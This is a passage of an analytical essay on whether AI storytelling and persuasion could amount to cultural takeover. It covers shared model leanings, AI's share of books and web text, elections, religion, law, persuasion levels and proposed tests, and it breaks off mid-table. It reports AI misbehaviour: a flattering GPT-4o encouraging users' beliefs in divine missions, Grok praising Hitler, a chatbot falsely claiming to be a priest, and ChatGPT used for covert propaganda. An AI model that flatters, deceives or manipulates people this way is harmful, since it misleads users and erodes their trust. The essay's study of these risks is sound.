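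These four conditions leave out organisers. The new Klan barely grew until it had paid recruiters, and RTLM's effect spread to other villages through existing militias. Organisation may also explain why an effect can outlast the story. Most of a chatbot's persuasive effect in an experiment is gone within a year, but Ang found more hate groups and hate crimes a century later in counties that had shown the film. The Klan chapters of the 1920s seem to account for nearly all of that link, although the calculation needs strong assumptions. Unlike a film, AI agents could take over some of an organiser's work, such as finding sympathisers and arranging meetings.

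### A medium that writes its own material

People wrote every message in these cases. Griffith adapted a novel, one of RTLM's founders gave its journalists scripts, and Rwandan scriptwriters worked the lessons into *New Dawn*. Facebook's algorithm only selected from existing posts. Before language models, no machine could write a convincing sermon or plot on request, so history contains no direct test of what happens when machines write the messages as well as distribute them.

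The past is therefore a better guide to how audiences and institutions respond to a story than to which stories a machine would tell. Human authors also faced limits. Griffith could make only one version of his film at a time, and the touring companies took almost five years to show it around the country. Courts could hold someone responsible, as they did with RTLM's founders. If AI stories share a slant that nobody intended, as Gwern suspected of the contest entries, there may be no author to hold responsible.

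But human authorship never guaranteed that anyone controlled a work's effects. Griffith said afterwards that he had "no idea" his film might be used to revive the Klan. Still, the film stayed the same as its effects spread, which gave opponents a fixed target and let the governor of Kansas ban it by name. If a company kept retraining its model on whatever held people's attention, officials would have no finished work to ban.

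## Whether machine storytellers cancel out or push the same way

Some sceptics expect the effects of AI storytelling to largely cancel out, because nobody controls every language model the way the German government controlled every radio station in the country from 1933. A party or church that dislikes what one model writes can switch to another. If every side has a capable model, each side's stories will weaken the effect of the others', as rival campaigns' adverts do now. The opposing view is that the rivals will all use a handful of models trained on much the same text, so any small leaning those models share will appear in every side's stories and won't cancel out.

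Both views can be right about the same piece of writing, so the dispute is over which leanings other writing counteracts. Suppose two parties use the same model to attack each other's tax plans. Their arguments about tax roughly cancel out. But if the model makes every paragraph sound a little more certain than its author was, both parties make public debate more strident, and nobody pushes the other way.

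### A thousand small nudges

Suppose 1,000 storytellers each nudge public opinion on some question by one point, up or down with equal chance. The average nudge is typically about 0.03 points from zero. Now suppose each storyteller has a 55% chance of nudging opinion up. About 550 nudge it up and 450 nudge it down, so the average is about 0.1 points up.

| Number of storytellers | Typical distance of the average from zero, if each nudge is a fair coin toss | Expected average, if each pushes upwards 55% of the time |
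|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.1 |

Adding storytellers averages out the chance differences between them but does not reduce a leaning they share. A reader would struggle to notice a slight leaning in any one storyteller, just as it takes roughly 800 tosses to reliably tell a coin that lands heads 55% of the time from a fair one.

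An average effect of zero can still be harmful. If half the public moves 13 points one way and half moves 13 points the other way, average opinion stays the same while the country splits. Ana and Ben also need to agree about what each will do, and two contradictory rumours about the jetty could leave each of them less sure of the other than before.

### How much machines now write

A shared leaning matters only if models write much of what people read. For books, the best evidence comes from Amazon's Kindle store. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, ran the full text of 14,419 self-published genre novels and other fiction through the AI detector Pangram. The books came out between January 2023 and March 2026, and none disclosed any use of AI. The researchers compared daily sales figures from a large publisher over each book's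 pre-orders and first 90 days on sale.

| Text that Pangram attributed to AI | Share of books | Share of copies sold | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25% of the book | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| More than 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

The books with the most AI text sell worse than average, but their share of all copies sold in a quarter rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% by the second quarter of 2026. The most successful one earned $643,000 in a year. *AI-Assisted Writing*, Krass's account of the same study for MIT, mentions a man who has 445 ChatGPT-written books on Amazon and tries to add ten a week, the most Amazon allows. Some of his books have never sold a copy.

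Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that this influx dilutes the market. Their most striking comparison is that the number of released books grew 38-fold while quarterly revenue grew only ninefold. But the book count is a running total that starts in January 2023, so it would have grown 13-fold over those 13 quarters even if authors had kept publishing at the same rate. They have better evidence from comparing equal sales periods, where new books without AI text earned less in 2025 than in 2023 in seven of the eight genres. The exception was fantasy and horror, the genre AI reached last, where such books earned more. Reimers and Waldfogel, two economists who also studied AI and book sales, conclude that AI has not displaced authors who were active before language models. Both findings could be true if established authors keep their readers while new authors struggle to find any.

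Estimates for the web vary more. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from a public archive and estimated that AI had written or edited text on about 24% of pages by August 2026. The figure was 33% for pages only in English and 17% for pages with no English. It was 27.5% on the sites that other sites link to least, such as those of hair salons and dog-walkers, and 11.6% on the few hundred best-connected sites. People spend more time on well-known sites, so AI's share of what they read is probably below 24%. The share of pages has grown by about eight percentage points a year since January 2025.

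Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found signs of AI on only 10% of English-language pages in July 2026. The share was over a third among pages published after ChatGPT's release, but only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date. Higher estimates are usually for new material. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) put AI's share of newly published websites at 35% by mid-2025. Search Engine Journal reports that the marketing firm Graphite estimated 49.9% for new English-language articles in early 2026, excluding forums and shop listings. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit that found AI in only about 9% of American newspaper articles from summer 2025, mostly in small local papers.

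### What detectors get wrong

All these figures depend on software that flags some human writing as AI-written and misses some AI writing. In Visokay and colleagues' tests, their main detector caught about 72% of wholly AI-written English texts. It also flagged 4.5% of English-only web pages from before 2022, when hardly any AI text existed.

Suppose AI wrote 240 of 1,000 pages. With those error rates, the detector would flag 173 of the 240 and wrongly flag 34 of the other 760, for a total of 207. Researchers who know the error rates can work backwards:

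true share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

This gives (0.207 − 0.045) / (0.72 − 0.045), or 24%. The estimate for all the pages is good even though people wrote about one in six of the flagged pages. The detector can therefore be useful for measuring how much of the web is AI-written, even though it is unsafe to use as grounds for accusing a particular writer.

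The correction depends on knowing the detector's error rates, which vary with the language of the text and the strictness of the settings. The detector caught only 36% of AI texts in languages other than English, and the test texts came from 2023 models. Bestvater and colleagues used the same detector but flagged only about 1% of .com pages from early 2021. Their settings were evidently stricter, so they wrongly flagged less human text but missed more AI text, and they didn't correct for the misses. That probably explains much of the gap between their figure of 10% and the 33% that Visokay and colleagues estimated for English-only pages.

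The Kindle study used a newer commercial version of Pangram, whose own evaluation gives a false-alarm rate of 0.04%. Even so, if Pangram checked a human-written novel in 200 separate passages and that rate applied to each, the novel would have about an 8% chance of at least one false alarm, which would move it out of the "none" category. False alarms are much less likely to affect the category above 25%. That category may even be too small, because Pangram misses most text from fine-tuned models.

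### Five models and one kind of story

Large amounts of AI text won't necessarily make culture more uniform if different models write differently. In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) tested this with 10,272 published short stories. They had one AI model infer a writing prompt from each story, then gave the prompt to five models from different companies: Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Kimi. The stories averaged almost 5,000 words. Another model then answered 304 questions about each one, such as how often the plot jumps in time.

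| Feature of the story | Human stories | AI stories |
|---|---|---|
| The narrator explains the theme | 52% | 77% |
| There are no subplots | 57% | 79% |
| The main character's choices settle the plot | 46% | 69% |
| The ending turns on inner understanding or acceptance | 27% | 47% |
| Physical sensations convey emotion | 38% | 81% |
| The text names specific books or authors | 47% | 24% |

A program could use choices like these, without prose style, to separate human stories from AI ones with a score of 93 out of 100. Claude's plots escalate less than the other models', and GPT often uses gossip to move a plot along. But even the two most different models were more like each other than any model was like the human writers. The human stories were also more varied, lying on average 22% further from the centre of their own group.

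*StoryScope* also reports that the human version was the rarest of the six in 58% of cases, where chance would give 17%. That measure favours the human stories, because it defines rarity as distance from the nearest other stories, and AI wrote five-sixths of the collection. The 22% figure doesn't have this flaw. Still, editors had chosen the human stories for anthologies, perhaps because they were unusual, while the AI stories were unselected first attempts.

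AI also affects variety when people use it for ideas. In a 2024 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, writers who got story ideas from AI wrote stories that readers rated more highly but that were more alike. This is a free-rider problem, because each writer gains by taking the suggestion while readers as a group lose some variety.

The evidence on factual writing is mixed. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (2026), Dolezal and colleagues found that more AI text online was associated with less variety in meaning, but not with a significant loss of accuracy or stylistic variety. *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information* (2025) reports the opposite result on meaning, as its title indicates. Both results could be true, because a model that rewrites one article may change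 its meaning, while thousands of people who ask for an article on the same subject may get similar ones.

The findings are more consistent on tone. Dolezal and colleagues linked AI text to more positive writing, and in the news experiment GPT, Llama and DeepSeek all made articles more positive. This bias could accumulate because no party or company campaigns for gloomier prose. However, Russell and colleagues found that 88% of Gemini's stories had bleak and oppressive settings.

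### Opinions that sound stronger than they are

People also use AI to express their own views. For *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026), Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs on political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another version from the person's rating of the proposal, their notes or their finished paragraph. The writers could edit the AI version until it reflected their opinion, but they changed it only 23% of the time. They preferred it to their own paragraph in 63% of cases.

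About 10,000 other people then read the paragraphs without knowing that AI had written any of them. On scales from 0 to 100, the AI versions made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme, 7.8 points more confident and 9.6 points more optimistic. They also made writers seem richer and better educated. The three models never distorted a trait in significantly different directions. Making writers seem more extreme doesn't favour the left or the right, so it could leave a country's average opinion unchanged while making both sides look further apart.

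This matters for coordination because it changes what people believe about each other. In the 1972 survey that Chwe cites, white Americans greatly overestimated their neighbours' support for segregation. If AI makes everyone's posts and letters sound more strident, readers could likewise conclude that compromise is hopeless even when most people would accept it.

The distortion also affected readers' trust and opinions. In a game with real money, readers could entrust up to 20 pence to a paragraph's author, and they gave about 1.6 pence more when AI had written the paragraph. AI paragraphs moved readers' opinions 1.4 points further than human paragraphs did. Both effects were largest where AI had most changed how the writer came across. But the readers knew nothing else about the writers, and friends or colleagues would be harder to mislead.

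An assistant can change its user's opinion too. In a 2023 study by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society, some with an assistant set to favour one side. Those who had this assistant wrote more in favour of that side and agreed with it more in a survey afterwards. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues later found similar shifts on subjects such as the death penalty, and warning people about the bias didn't prevent them. The researchers had biased these assistants deliberately, so the results show that an assistant's bias can pass to its users, but not that ordinary assistants have a political bias.

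### Words people pick up

If people pick up AI's habits, those habits could persist even in text written without AI. Bestvater and colleagues found that words AI favours, such as "delve" and "tapestry", more than doubled in frequency on recent web pages between early 2023 and 2026. Much of that increase comes from text AI wrote. Most of the increase came within 2023, when AI had written few pages, so part of it may be due to the mix of pages in the earliest sample.

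Speech is a better test. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development transcribed hundreds of thousands of academic talks on YouTube and podcast episodes. Words typical of ChatGPT, including "delve" and "meticulous", became more common after its release. Some speakers may have been reading from scripts written with AI's help, but that is less likely in a conversational podcast. The finding shows that a habit can pass from a few models into human conversation within a couple of years. It doesn't show that values can spread the same way, because saying "delve" doesn't commit anyone to a belief.

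### Who controls the models

Nobody seems to have planned any of these leanings. Another view is that the danger lies with the companies and governments that can introduce a leaning on purpose. The clearest examples involve Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. In February 2025 users discovered an instruction for Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI blamed an employee and removed it. In May Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI said that somebody had changed its instructions without permission. In July, after xAI had instructed it not to avoid politically incorrect claims, Grok praised Hitler, and the company apologised.

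Governments can influence several companies at once. Chinese rules have required public AI services to uphold "core socialist values" since 2023, and DeepSeek's chatbot avoids discussing the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings. In July 2025 Trump ordered American federal agencies to buy only language models that are "ideologically neutral". The order doesn't cover what companies offer the public, but it lets officials judge which answers count as neutral.

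Grok's changes were crude enough that users noticed them quickly. A company that tilted its model's answers only as much as the 55% coin is biased could probably hide it from any one user, because few people ask 800 political questions. But an outside auditor could ask that many in an afternoon and compare the answers with those of other models. So secret tilting is risky for a company as long as auditors have access and the model answers them as it answers everyone else.

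Competition is a good defence against an owner's political influence. While Grok was producing answers about South Africa, its rivals were not, and anyone who distrusted Grok could use one of them instead. The influence of owners with different politics may even cancel out, as the sceptics expect. Competition fails as a defence if one government controls all the models available in a country, or if most people never change the assistant that came with their phone.

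Open models, which anyone can download and modify, make such control harder. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity released a version of a DeepSeek model that it had retrained to answer questions the Chinese government censors. But being open doesn't necessarily make a model write differently. DeepSeek and Kimi are both open, and in *StoryScope* their stories were so similar to Gemini's that the program often confused the three. DeepSeek also distorted writers' opinions in the same directions as Claude and ChatGPT.

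Competition may even strengthen the leanings that models share, because customers like some of them. Röttger and colleagues generated several AI drafts and chose the one closest to the writer's own position. This reduced the exaggeration of writers' political views by 55%, but the share of writers who preferred the AI version fell from 59% to 49%. Writers had said they didn't want to seem more extreme, but the less exaggerated drafts also made them sound less confident and less clear. If only one company fixed the problem, it could lose customers to those that didn't.

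Asking a model for a different style doesn't always work. When Röttger and colleagues instructed the models to preserve the writer's position, the exaggeration didn't fall significantly. Warning writers about it didn't make them edit more. Retraining has a much larger effect, as the earlier experiment with celebrated authors showed, and it is cheap enough that a novelist or a newspaper might pay for a distinctive voice. Someone answering a letter from the council probably won't pay for one, and would first have to notice that the draft sounds like everybody else's.

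## What has happened to elections, religion and law so far

In 2023 Harari asked readers to imagine what AI-generated political content could do to the 2024 American presidential race, and he expected AI to later produce laws and religions. Those forecasts can now be compared with events, but most of the figures count how often people used AI, such as how many adverts they made with it. Use can grow greatly without changing who wins an election or what a congregation believes, so showing that AI had an effect requires separate evidence.

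### The elections of 2024

Researchers who looked for AI's effects on the 2024 elections found very little. The Alan Turing Institute counted only 27 viral pieces of AI-generated content across that summer's British, French and European elections, according to PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Images and Deepfakes Had Little Effect on 2024 Elections* (2024), which summarises Financial Times reporting. In the United States, the News Literacy Project documented nearly 1,000 examples of misinformation about the presidential race and linked only 6% of them to generative AI. According to the technology site CTech, the research centre CETaS concluded that AI-based disinformation had no measurable impact on the American results and mainly reinforced existing opinions.

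PetaPixel attributes this mostly to AI images still looking less realistic than photographs. Herbert Chang, a social scientist quoted by PolitiFact, thought that traditional formats were still more effective and noted that accounts with large followings used AI less. Better images should have more effect if poor quality was the problem, but they may change little if propagandists already had methods that worked well enough.

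A finding of "no measurable impact" also doesn't rule out a small one. Tech Brew's *What happened to the 'AI election'?* (2024) found no clear-cut evidence that AI had mattered, but some experts cautioned that the full story wasn't known yet. R Street's *AI and the 2024 Election Part III* agrees that deepfakes played a minor role, but treats false claims about how officials run an election as a special case. A campaign has a strong motive to expose a fake video that attacks its candidate, but nobody has quite the same motive to defend the counting of votes. So when a false video about Bucks County, Pennsylvania, cast doubt on the process, the government had to answer it.

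### The midterms of 2026

Campaigns used far more AI in the American midterm elections of November 2026. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, had found 33 AI-made adverts by May and at least 164 by early September. Just under $80 million had been spent on those 164, according to the group's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). The group searched for disclaimers, followed news reports and looked for AI visuals, so it missed adverts that nobody had noticed or labelled. Spending later reached $187 million, more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, according to Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026). But this was only about 2% of the $10.8 billion that the tracking firm AdImpact had projected for all political advertising in the cycle.

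Republican-affiliated groups made 90% of the AI adverts, but the Democrats won control of Congress. James Talarico, a Democrat who was one of the year's most deepfaked candidates, won a Senate seat in Texas. The natural conclusion is the headline of Javaid (2026), *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*. Republican strategists told Javaid that campaigns were still learning how to use AI.

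In October 2025, days before Ireland's presidential election, a fake news bulletin appeared to show the candidate Catherine Connolly pulling out of the race. She won with 63% of the vote.

These results count against an overwhelming effect, but they can't rule out a modest one. The president's party nearly always loses seats in midterm elections, and the Republicans might have lost by more without the adverts. Final polls of Senate races often miss the margin by several points, so nobody could detect a one-point effect by comparing the polls with the results. Still, one side made nearly all the AI adverts, so rival AI campaigns were not cancelling each other out. If such adverts could easily swing an election, there should have been some sign of it in this one.

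AI may have mattered more as a political issue than as a tool for making adverts. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) reports that voters' anger about data centres helped the Democrats in key races, while well-funded groups that wanted faster AI development struggled to turn their money into victories. This backlash is a peaceful version of the resistance that Jedlička expected.

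Harari's first proposed rule, that AI should have to disclose itself, has made only partial progress. At least 29 states restrict or prohibit AI in campaign adverts, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026). But Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that more than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure. Many of the state laws cover only deceptive material, or only the weeks before a vote.

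Covert propaganda also got past editors. In October OpenAI said it had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write almost 100 news stories for small and medium-sized outlets around the world. Some legitimate outlets published them, according to *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026). The operation shows that AI can write stories good enough for a busy newsroom to publish, but not that the stories changed readers' minds.

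### Chatbots that talk to voters

In experiments, chatbots that argue with people have moved opinion much further than a single advert or message usually does. Campaigns have been slow to use such chatbots. In December 2023 Shamaine Daniels, a Democrat running for Congress in Pennsylvania, used an AI caller named Ashley to phone voters, and she lost the primary the following April. More than two years later, a Republican operative still described AI agents that phone voters as something on the horizon, according to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026). Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that campaigns and covert operations now use AI to hold text conversations with the public. Neither these reports nor a campaign's win or loss can show how much its chatbot contributed to the result.

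Voters have shown little interest in being governed by a chatbot. In 2024 a man ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, promising to let a bot make the decisions, and got 327 votes, about 3%. A British businessman who stood for Parliament as "AI Steve" got 179. But in Japan, the engineer Takahiro Anno ran for governor of Tokyo in 2024 with an AI version of himself that answered about 8,600 questions from the public, and he came fifth with more than 150,000 votes. His party, Team Mirai, won 11 seats in the lower house of parliament in February 2026. Voters there were choosing human politicians who used AI to explain themselves and listen, and nobody can separate the chatbot's contribution from Anno's own appeal.

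Voters can also go to a chatbot themselves. By 2026, 49% of American adults had used one, up from 33% in 2024, according to *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026). About a quarter use one daily (Pew Research Center, 2026). Far fewer use them for politics. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026) reports a May poll in which 15% of registered voters planned to seek political information from chatbots. By October, only 8% of adults had used one for information about the election, according to *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026). The two surveys covered different groups, so the gap doesn't prove that people dropped their plans.

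Trust is lower still, with only 1% of respondents considering AI their most credible source of election information in a survey by a political consultants' foundation, cited in Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). In 2025, 9% of Americans got news of any kind from chatbots often or sometimes and 75% never did, according to Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT*. The share has risen since, but 57% of those who get news this way say they see inaccurate information at least sometimes, as Haner (2026) reports in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*.

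But people can read AI writing without trusting it or choosing to use it. Search companies decide to show AI summaries in their results, and 77% of American adults say they see these summaries at least sometimes (Eddy, 2026, *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*).

Voters mostly ask chatbots for facts about elections, and most of the answers are correct. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes an analysis of two collections of real conversations, in which 5% to 18% of queries were political. Users asked for facts, such as the date of the election, much more often than they asked whom to vote for. Another researcher found that chatbot answers about who could vote, and when, where and how, were generally accurate 92% to 95% of the time, with lower accuracy in Spanish. If errors are independent, a voter who asks four questions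 has a 19% to 28% chance of getting at least one wrong answer. A wrong answer about a polling place can keep someone from voting without changing their political views.

Asking chatbots for voting advice is riskier than asking them for facts about an election. Before the Dutch election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority gave four chatbots the views of imaginary voters and asked which party each voter should choose. In more than half of cases, the chatbots named either Geert Wilders's PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks–PvdA, even when the voter's views came from another party's programme. Competition between companies doesn't remove a leaning that their chatbots share. This one seems to have had little chance to affect results so far because few people ask chatbots how to vote.

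Campaigns are preparing for more voters to ask AI about candidates, and they are trying to influence its answers, much as politicians used to court newspaper editors. Xinhua reports that a left-wing group, Run for Something, has launched a platform that tracks language models' answers about candidates and suggests ways to change them. Eric Wilson, who runs a conservative counterpart, told The Atlantic, "We're campaigning for the AI vote now."

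### Sermons, scriptures and followers

AI has written plenty of religious text. In June 2023 more than 300 people filled a Protestant church in Fürth, Germany, for a 40-minute service that the theologian Jonas Simmerlein had made almost entirely with ChatGPT. Avatars on a screen led the prayers and preached. Some of the congregation laughed at the avatars' deadpan delivery, and one woman told the Associated Press that the service had no heart and no soul. A chapel in Lucerne, Switzerland, put an AI Jesus in its confessional for two months in 2024. About two-thirds of the visitors who gave feedback called it a spiritual experience. The chapel's theologian, Marco Schmid, still didn't want to install it permanently, because he thought the responsibility would be too great.

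Both were experiments that human clergy started and ended. Mindar, a robot that has preached a fixed sermon at the Kodaiji temple in Kyoto since 2019, has lasted longer. In a 2023 study, the psychologist Joshua Conrad Jackson and colleagues found that worshippers at Kodaiji considered the robot less credible than human preachers. In their randomised experiment at a Taoist temple in Singapore, people who heard a robot preach were also less committed to their religion afterwards than those who heard a person. The researchers think that a preacher has to seem to have a mind and to believe the message. A language model might be more credible than Mindar because it can answer questions. But the results are evidence against Harari's idea that command of the texts is enough for religious authority.

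The entirely new religions have depended heavily on people. Anthony Levandowski, a former Google engineer, founded Way of the Future, a church devoted to AI. He closed it around the end of 2020 and announced its revival in 2023. In 2024 the artist Andy Ayrey let two copies of the AI model Claude talk to each other without supervision, and they produced a mock religion based on an obscene internet picture. Ayrey then trained another model, Truth Terminal, which promoted the joke on X. An anonymous person created a cryptocurrency based on it, and the currency's total value passed $1 billion that November before falling by more than 90%. The machine-written scripture had moved real money, but speculators didn't have to believe in it to buy the currency, because they only had to expect that others would buy it too.

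The most famous case comes from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Within days, agents had set up a faith called Crustafarianism, with prophets, a website and tenets such as "Memory is sacred". The security company Wiz then found that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each, and that nothing stopped a person from posting as an agent. So it is hard to tell how much of the religion the agents invented and how much their owners requested. Agents also post whenever someone runs them, so their activity isn't evidence of devotion. None of these inventions is known to have attracted a lasting human congregation.

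More seriously, some people treat a chatbot as a spiritual authority. From the spring of 2025, families told reporters about relatives who believed that ChatGPT had revealed cosmic truths or given them a divine mission. The writer Adele Lopez collected many cases in which users posted strikingly similar AI-written texts about spirals, recursion and awakening, and the chatbot's persona encouraged them to spread the message. Many involved GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI admitted had become too flattering after an update that April. The similarity probably came from the models. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that two copies of its Claude Opus 4, left to talk freely, usually drifted towards talk of gratitude and cosmic unity.

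These groups are the closest thing to the cults that Harari forecast, and they had no human prophet. But they depended on OpenAI, which withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, restored it to paying users within days when people protested, and removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026. The protests delayed the removal by six months, but they came mostly from people attached to the model as a companion or a working tool, not from believers. Nobody has a reliable count of the believers. Some of them moved their personas to other models.

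Established churches have accepted AI as a tool but rejected it as a minister. The American group Catholic Answers launched an AI priest, "Father Justin", in April 2024. It told users it was a real priest and reportedly said a baby could be baptised in Gatorade. Within days, the group was presenting it as a layman called Justin. In January 2025 the Vatican warned that replacing God with something people have made is idolatry. Pope Leo XIV has refused to let anyone create an AI version of him, and in February 2026 he told priests in Rome not to write their homilies with AI, because AI can't share a faith.

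Religious apps may have more influence than any of the new cults because they draw on scriptures whose authority their users already accept. The New York Times reported in 2025 that one of them, Bible Chat, had passed 30 million downloads. Many people who download an app stop using it, but those who continue may ask it questions they would once have asked a pastor. In India, the news site Rest of World found in 2023 that some chatbots speaking as the god Krishna condoned killing when duty required it.

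### Who signs the judgment

In 2023, Porto Alegre, a city in southern Brazil, passed what was probably the first law written by ChatGPT. Councillor Ramiro Rosário asked ChatGPT for a rule to stop the city from charging people for replacing stolen water meters. He submitted the result to the 36-member council without saying where it came from, and the council passed it unanimously. He disclosed ChatGPT's role only after it became law. People kept the final say, since Rosário chose the subject and the councillors voted, but the council didn't know it was approving a text written by AI.

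Some governments want to use AI routinely to draft laws and regulations. The United Arab Emirates announced in 2025 that AI would help write and amend its laws. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini, and that the department's top lawyer had told staff the rules needed to be only "good enough", not perfect. An official would still sign each regulation, but how much of a check that provides depends on whether anyone has time to read the draft properly.

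Courts have already had to deal with AI errors that nobody checked for. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin has since listed more than 1,000 court decisions around the world that deal with AI fabrications. Judges have also missed such errors. In 2025 two US federal judges withdrew rulings that contained errors such as invented quotations, and later told the Senate that an intern had used ChatGPT on one and a clerk had used Perplexity on the other. Lawyers in both cases spotted the mistakes. The adversarial system worked as a check because somebody stood to lose from the error. A slightly slanted summary of a real case would be harder to catch than an invented case, which a lawyer can check by looking it up.

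In 2023, a judge in Cartagena, Colombia, consulted ChatGPT about whether an autistic boy's insurer should pay for his treatment and transport. Colombia's Constitutional Court accepted the ruling in 2024 because the judge had reached a decision before turning to the chatbot, but it said that AI must never replace a judge's own reasoning. China's Supreme People's Court had taken much the same position in 2022. The European Union's AI Act classes systems that help judges interpret and apply the law as high-risk, and its preamble says that a human must make the final decision.

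Private arbitration has gone slightly further. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes argued only in writing. It drafts the decision, and a human arbitrator reviews and issues it. Both sides must agree to use it.

At a sentencing in May 2025, the family of Christopher Pelkey, whom another driver had shot dead in Arizona, played an AI video in which Pelkey appeared to forgive his killer. The judge praised the video and imposed ten and a half years, a year more than prosecutors had asked for. The video may not have affected the sentence, since a plea for forgiveness is hardly a reason to lengthen it. Pelkey's sister had written the words, so AI supplied only a face and a voice, and the court listened because a grieving family presented them.

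### Persons on paper

Lawmakers have mostly moved away from AI personhood. The European Parliament suggested a special status of "electronic persons" for advanced robots in 2017, but the European Commission never proposed one. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have since passed laws against treating AI as a legal person. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also stop anyone from marrying an AI and would make people responsible for harm their systems cause. Milei's plan for Argentina is the main exception, though the draft keeps humans in charge of some duties.

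Courts have reached similar conclusions in ordinary disputes. Britain's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an AI can't be the inventor named on a patent, and an American appeals court ruled in 2025 that it can't be the author of a copyrighted work. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its website's chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The chatbot had misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares, and the tribunal made the airline pay the passenger about 800 Canadian dollars. Treating the chatbot as a person could have benefited the airline by leaving the passenger with a claim against something that owned nothing.

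### How much a quiet record is worth

These events reach only the mildest of the three grades of risk, and only in some places, so they don't amount to cultural takeover. Invented legal cases and fake reporters have disrupted courts and newsrooms, though both caught many of them. AI now does some of the drafting that people used to do, but voters, clergy and judges can still go back to human writers.

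The quiet record so far is weak evidence about much stronger systems, because many people who fear takeover didn't expect it by 2026. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that AI will eventually upend elections. The sooner they would expect the upheaval if the fear is right, the more a quiet record should lower that estimate. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic.

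| If the fear is right, chance that upheaval would have come by now | Belief in the fear after a quiet record |
|---|---|
| 10% | 47% |
| 30% | 41% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 95% | 5% |

With the numbers in the first row, an uneventful record hardly matters. But the number in the left-hand column has to rise as AI improves and spreads. If someone keeps it at 10% however strong the models become, no election could count against their theory.

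In 2024 people could explain the lack of an upheaval in elections by saying that the technology wasn't good enough, but AI has since beaten champion debaters in typed conversation. For persuasion, the best remaining explanation is that too few people consult chatbots about elections, since only 8% of American adults had asked one about the midterms. If half of American adults did so in a future election and nothing unusual happened, that explanation would fail too. Kulveit and colleagues could defend their forecast for longer, because they expect a slow loss of influence that might never produce an upheaval, but this also makes the forecast harder to check against a single election.

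## Which observations would tell the two views apart

Both sides can explain an election in which AI has no visible effect, so elections alone are unlikely to settle the dispute. It would be a better test if each side predicted a specific result in advance. They would also have to agree on how powerful an AI they are arguing about, because they often have different levels in mind.

### Five levels of persuasion

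A scale proposed on the forum LessWrong sorts the persuasive power that an AI might have into five levels:

1. **Subhuman:** less persuasive than a reasonably good salesperson.
2. **Ordinary human:** about as persuasive as the best salesperson at a local car dealership.
3. **Charismatic leader:** able to get people to devote their lives to a cause, as very few humans can.
4. **Hypnotic:** more powerful than any human, either because it works like a charismatic leader on huge numbers of people individually or because it gets people to do things they would never normally do.
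5. **Arbitrary control:** able to make anyone do anything their body is capable of.

The scale's author would be surprised if AI got further than mass-produced charisma. A sceptic who says that no ten words could make a person kill themselves is rejecting level five. Someone who worries because AI beat champion debaters has in mind an AI a little above level two, at least in typed arguments about policy. They can both be right, because they are talking about different levels. Harari's later argument requires even less persuasive skill, because a bank can hand its loan decisions to an AI that is bad at persuading people.

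In the tests below, "serious risk" means a realistic prospect of cultural takeover within a few decades, whatever level of persuasion that requires.

### Seven tests

| Test and measure | What to expect if the risk is serious | What sceptics expect | What the result could not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Newer models:** persuasive effect of each new model, with one old model in every round | The effect keeps rising | It levels off | Whether people would listen outside an experiment |
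| **Lasting effects:** views and costly actions a year later | Repeated conversations add up and change what people do | Views drift back and costly actions hardly change | Whether people would act together |
| **Equal opponents:** views after people hear equally able AIs on both sides | Both AIs push the same way on something neither was arguing about | The effects cancel out | What happens where one side controls every model |
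| **Beliefs about others:** what people think their neighbours believe and will do | AI stories shift these estimates, even if private views stay the same | The estimates hardly move | Whether penalties would outweigh the shift |
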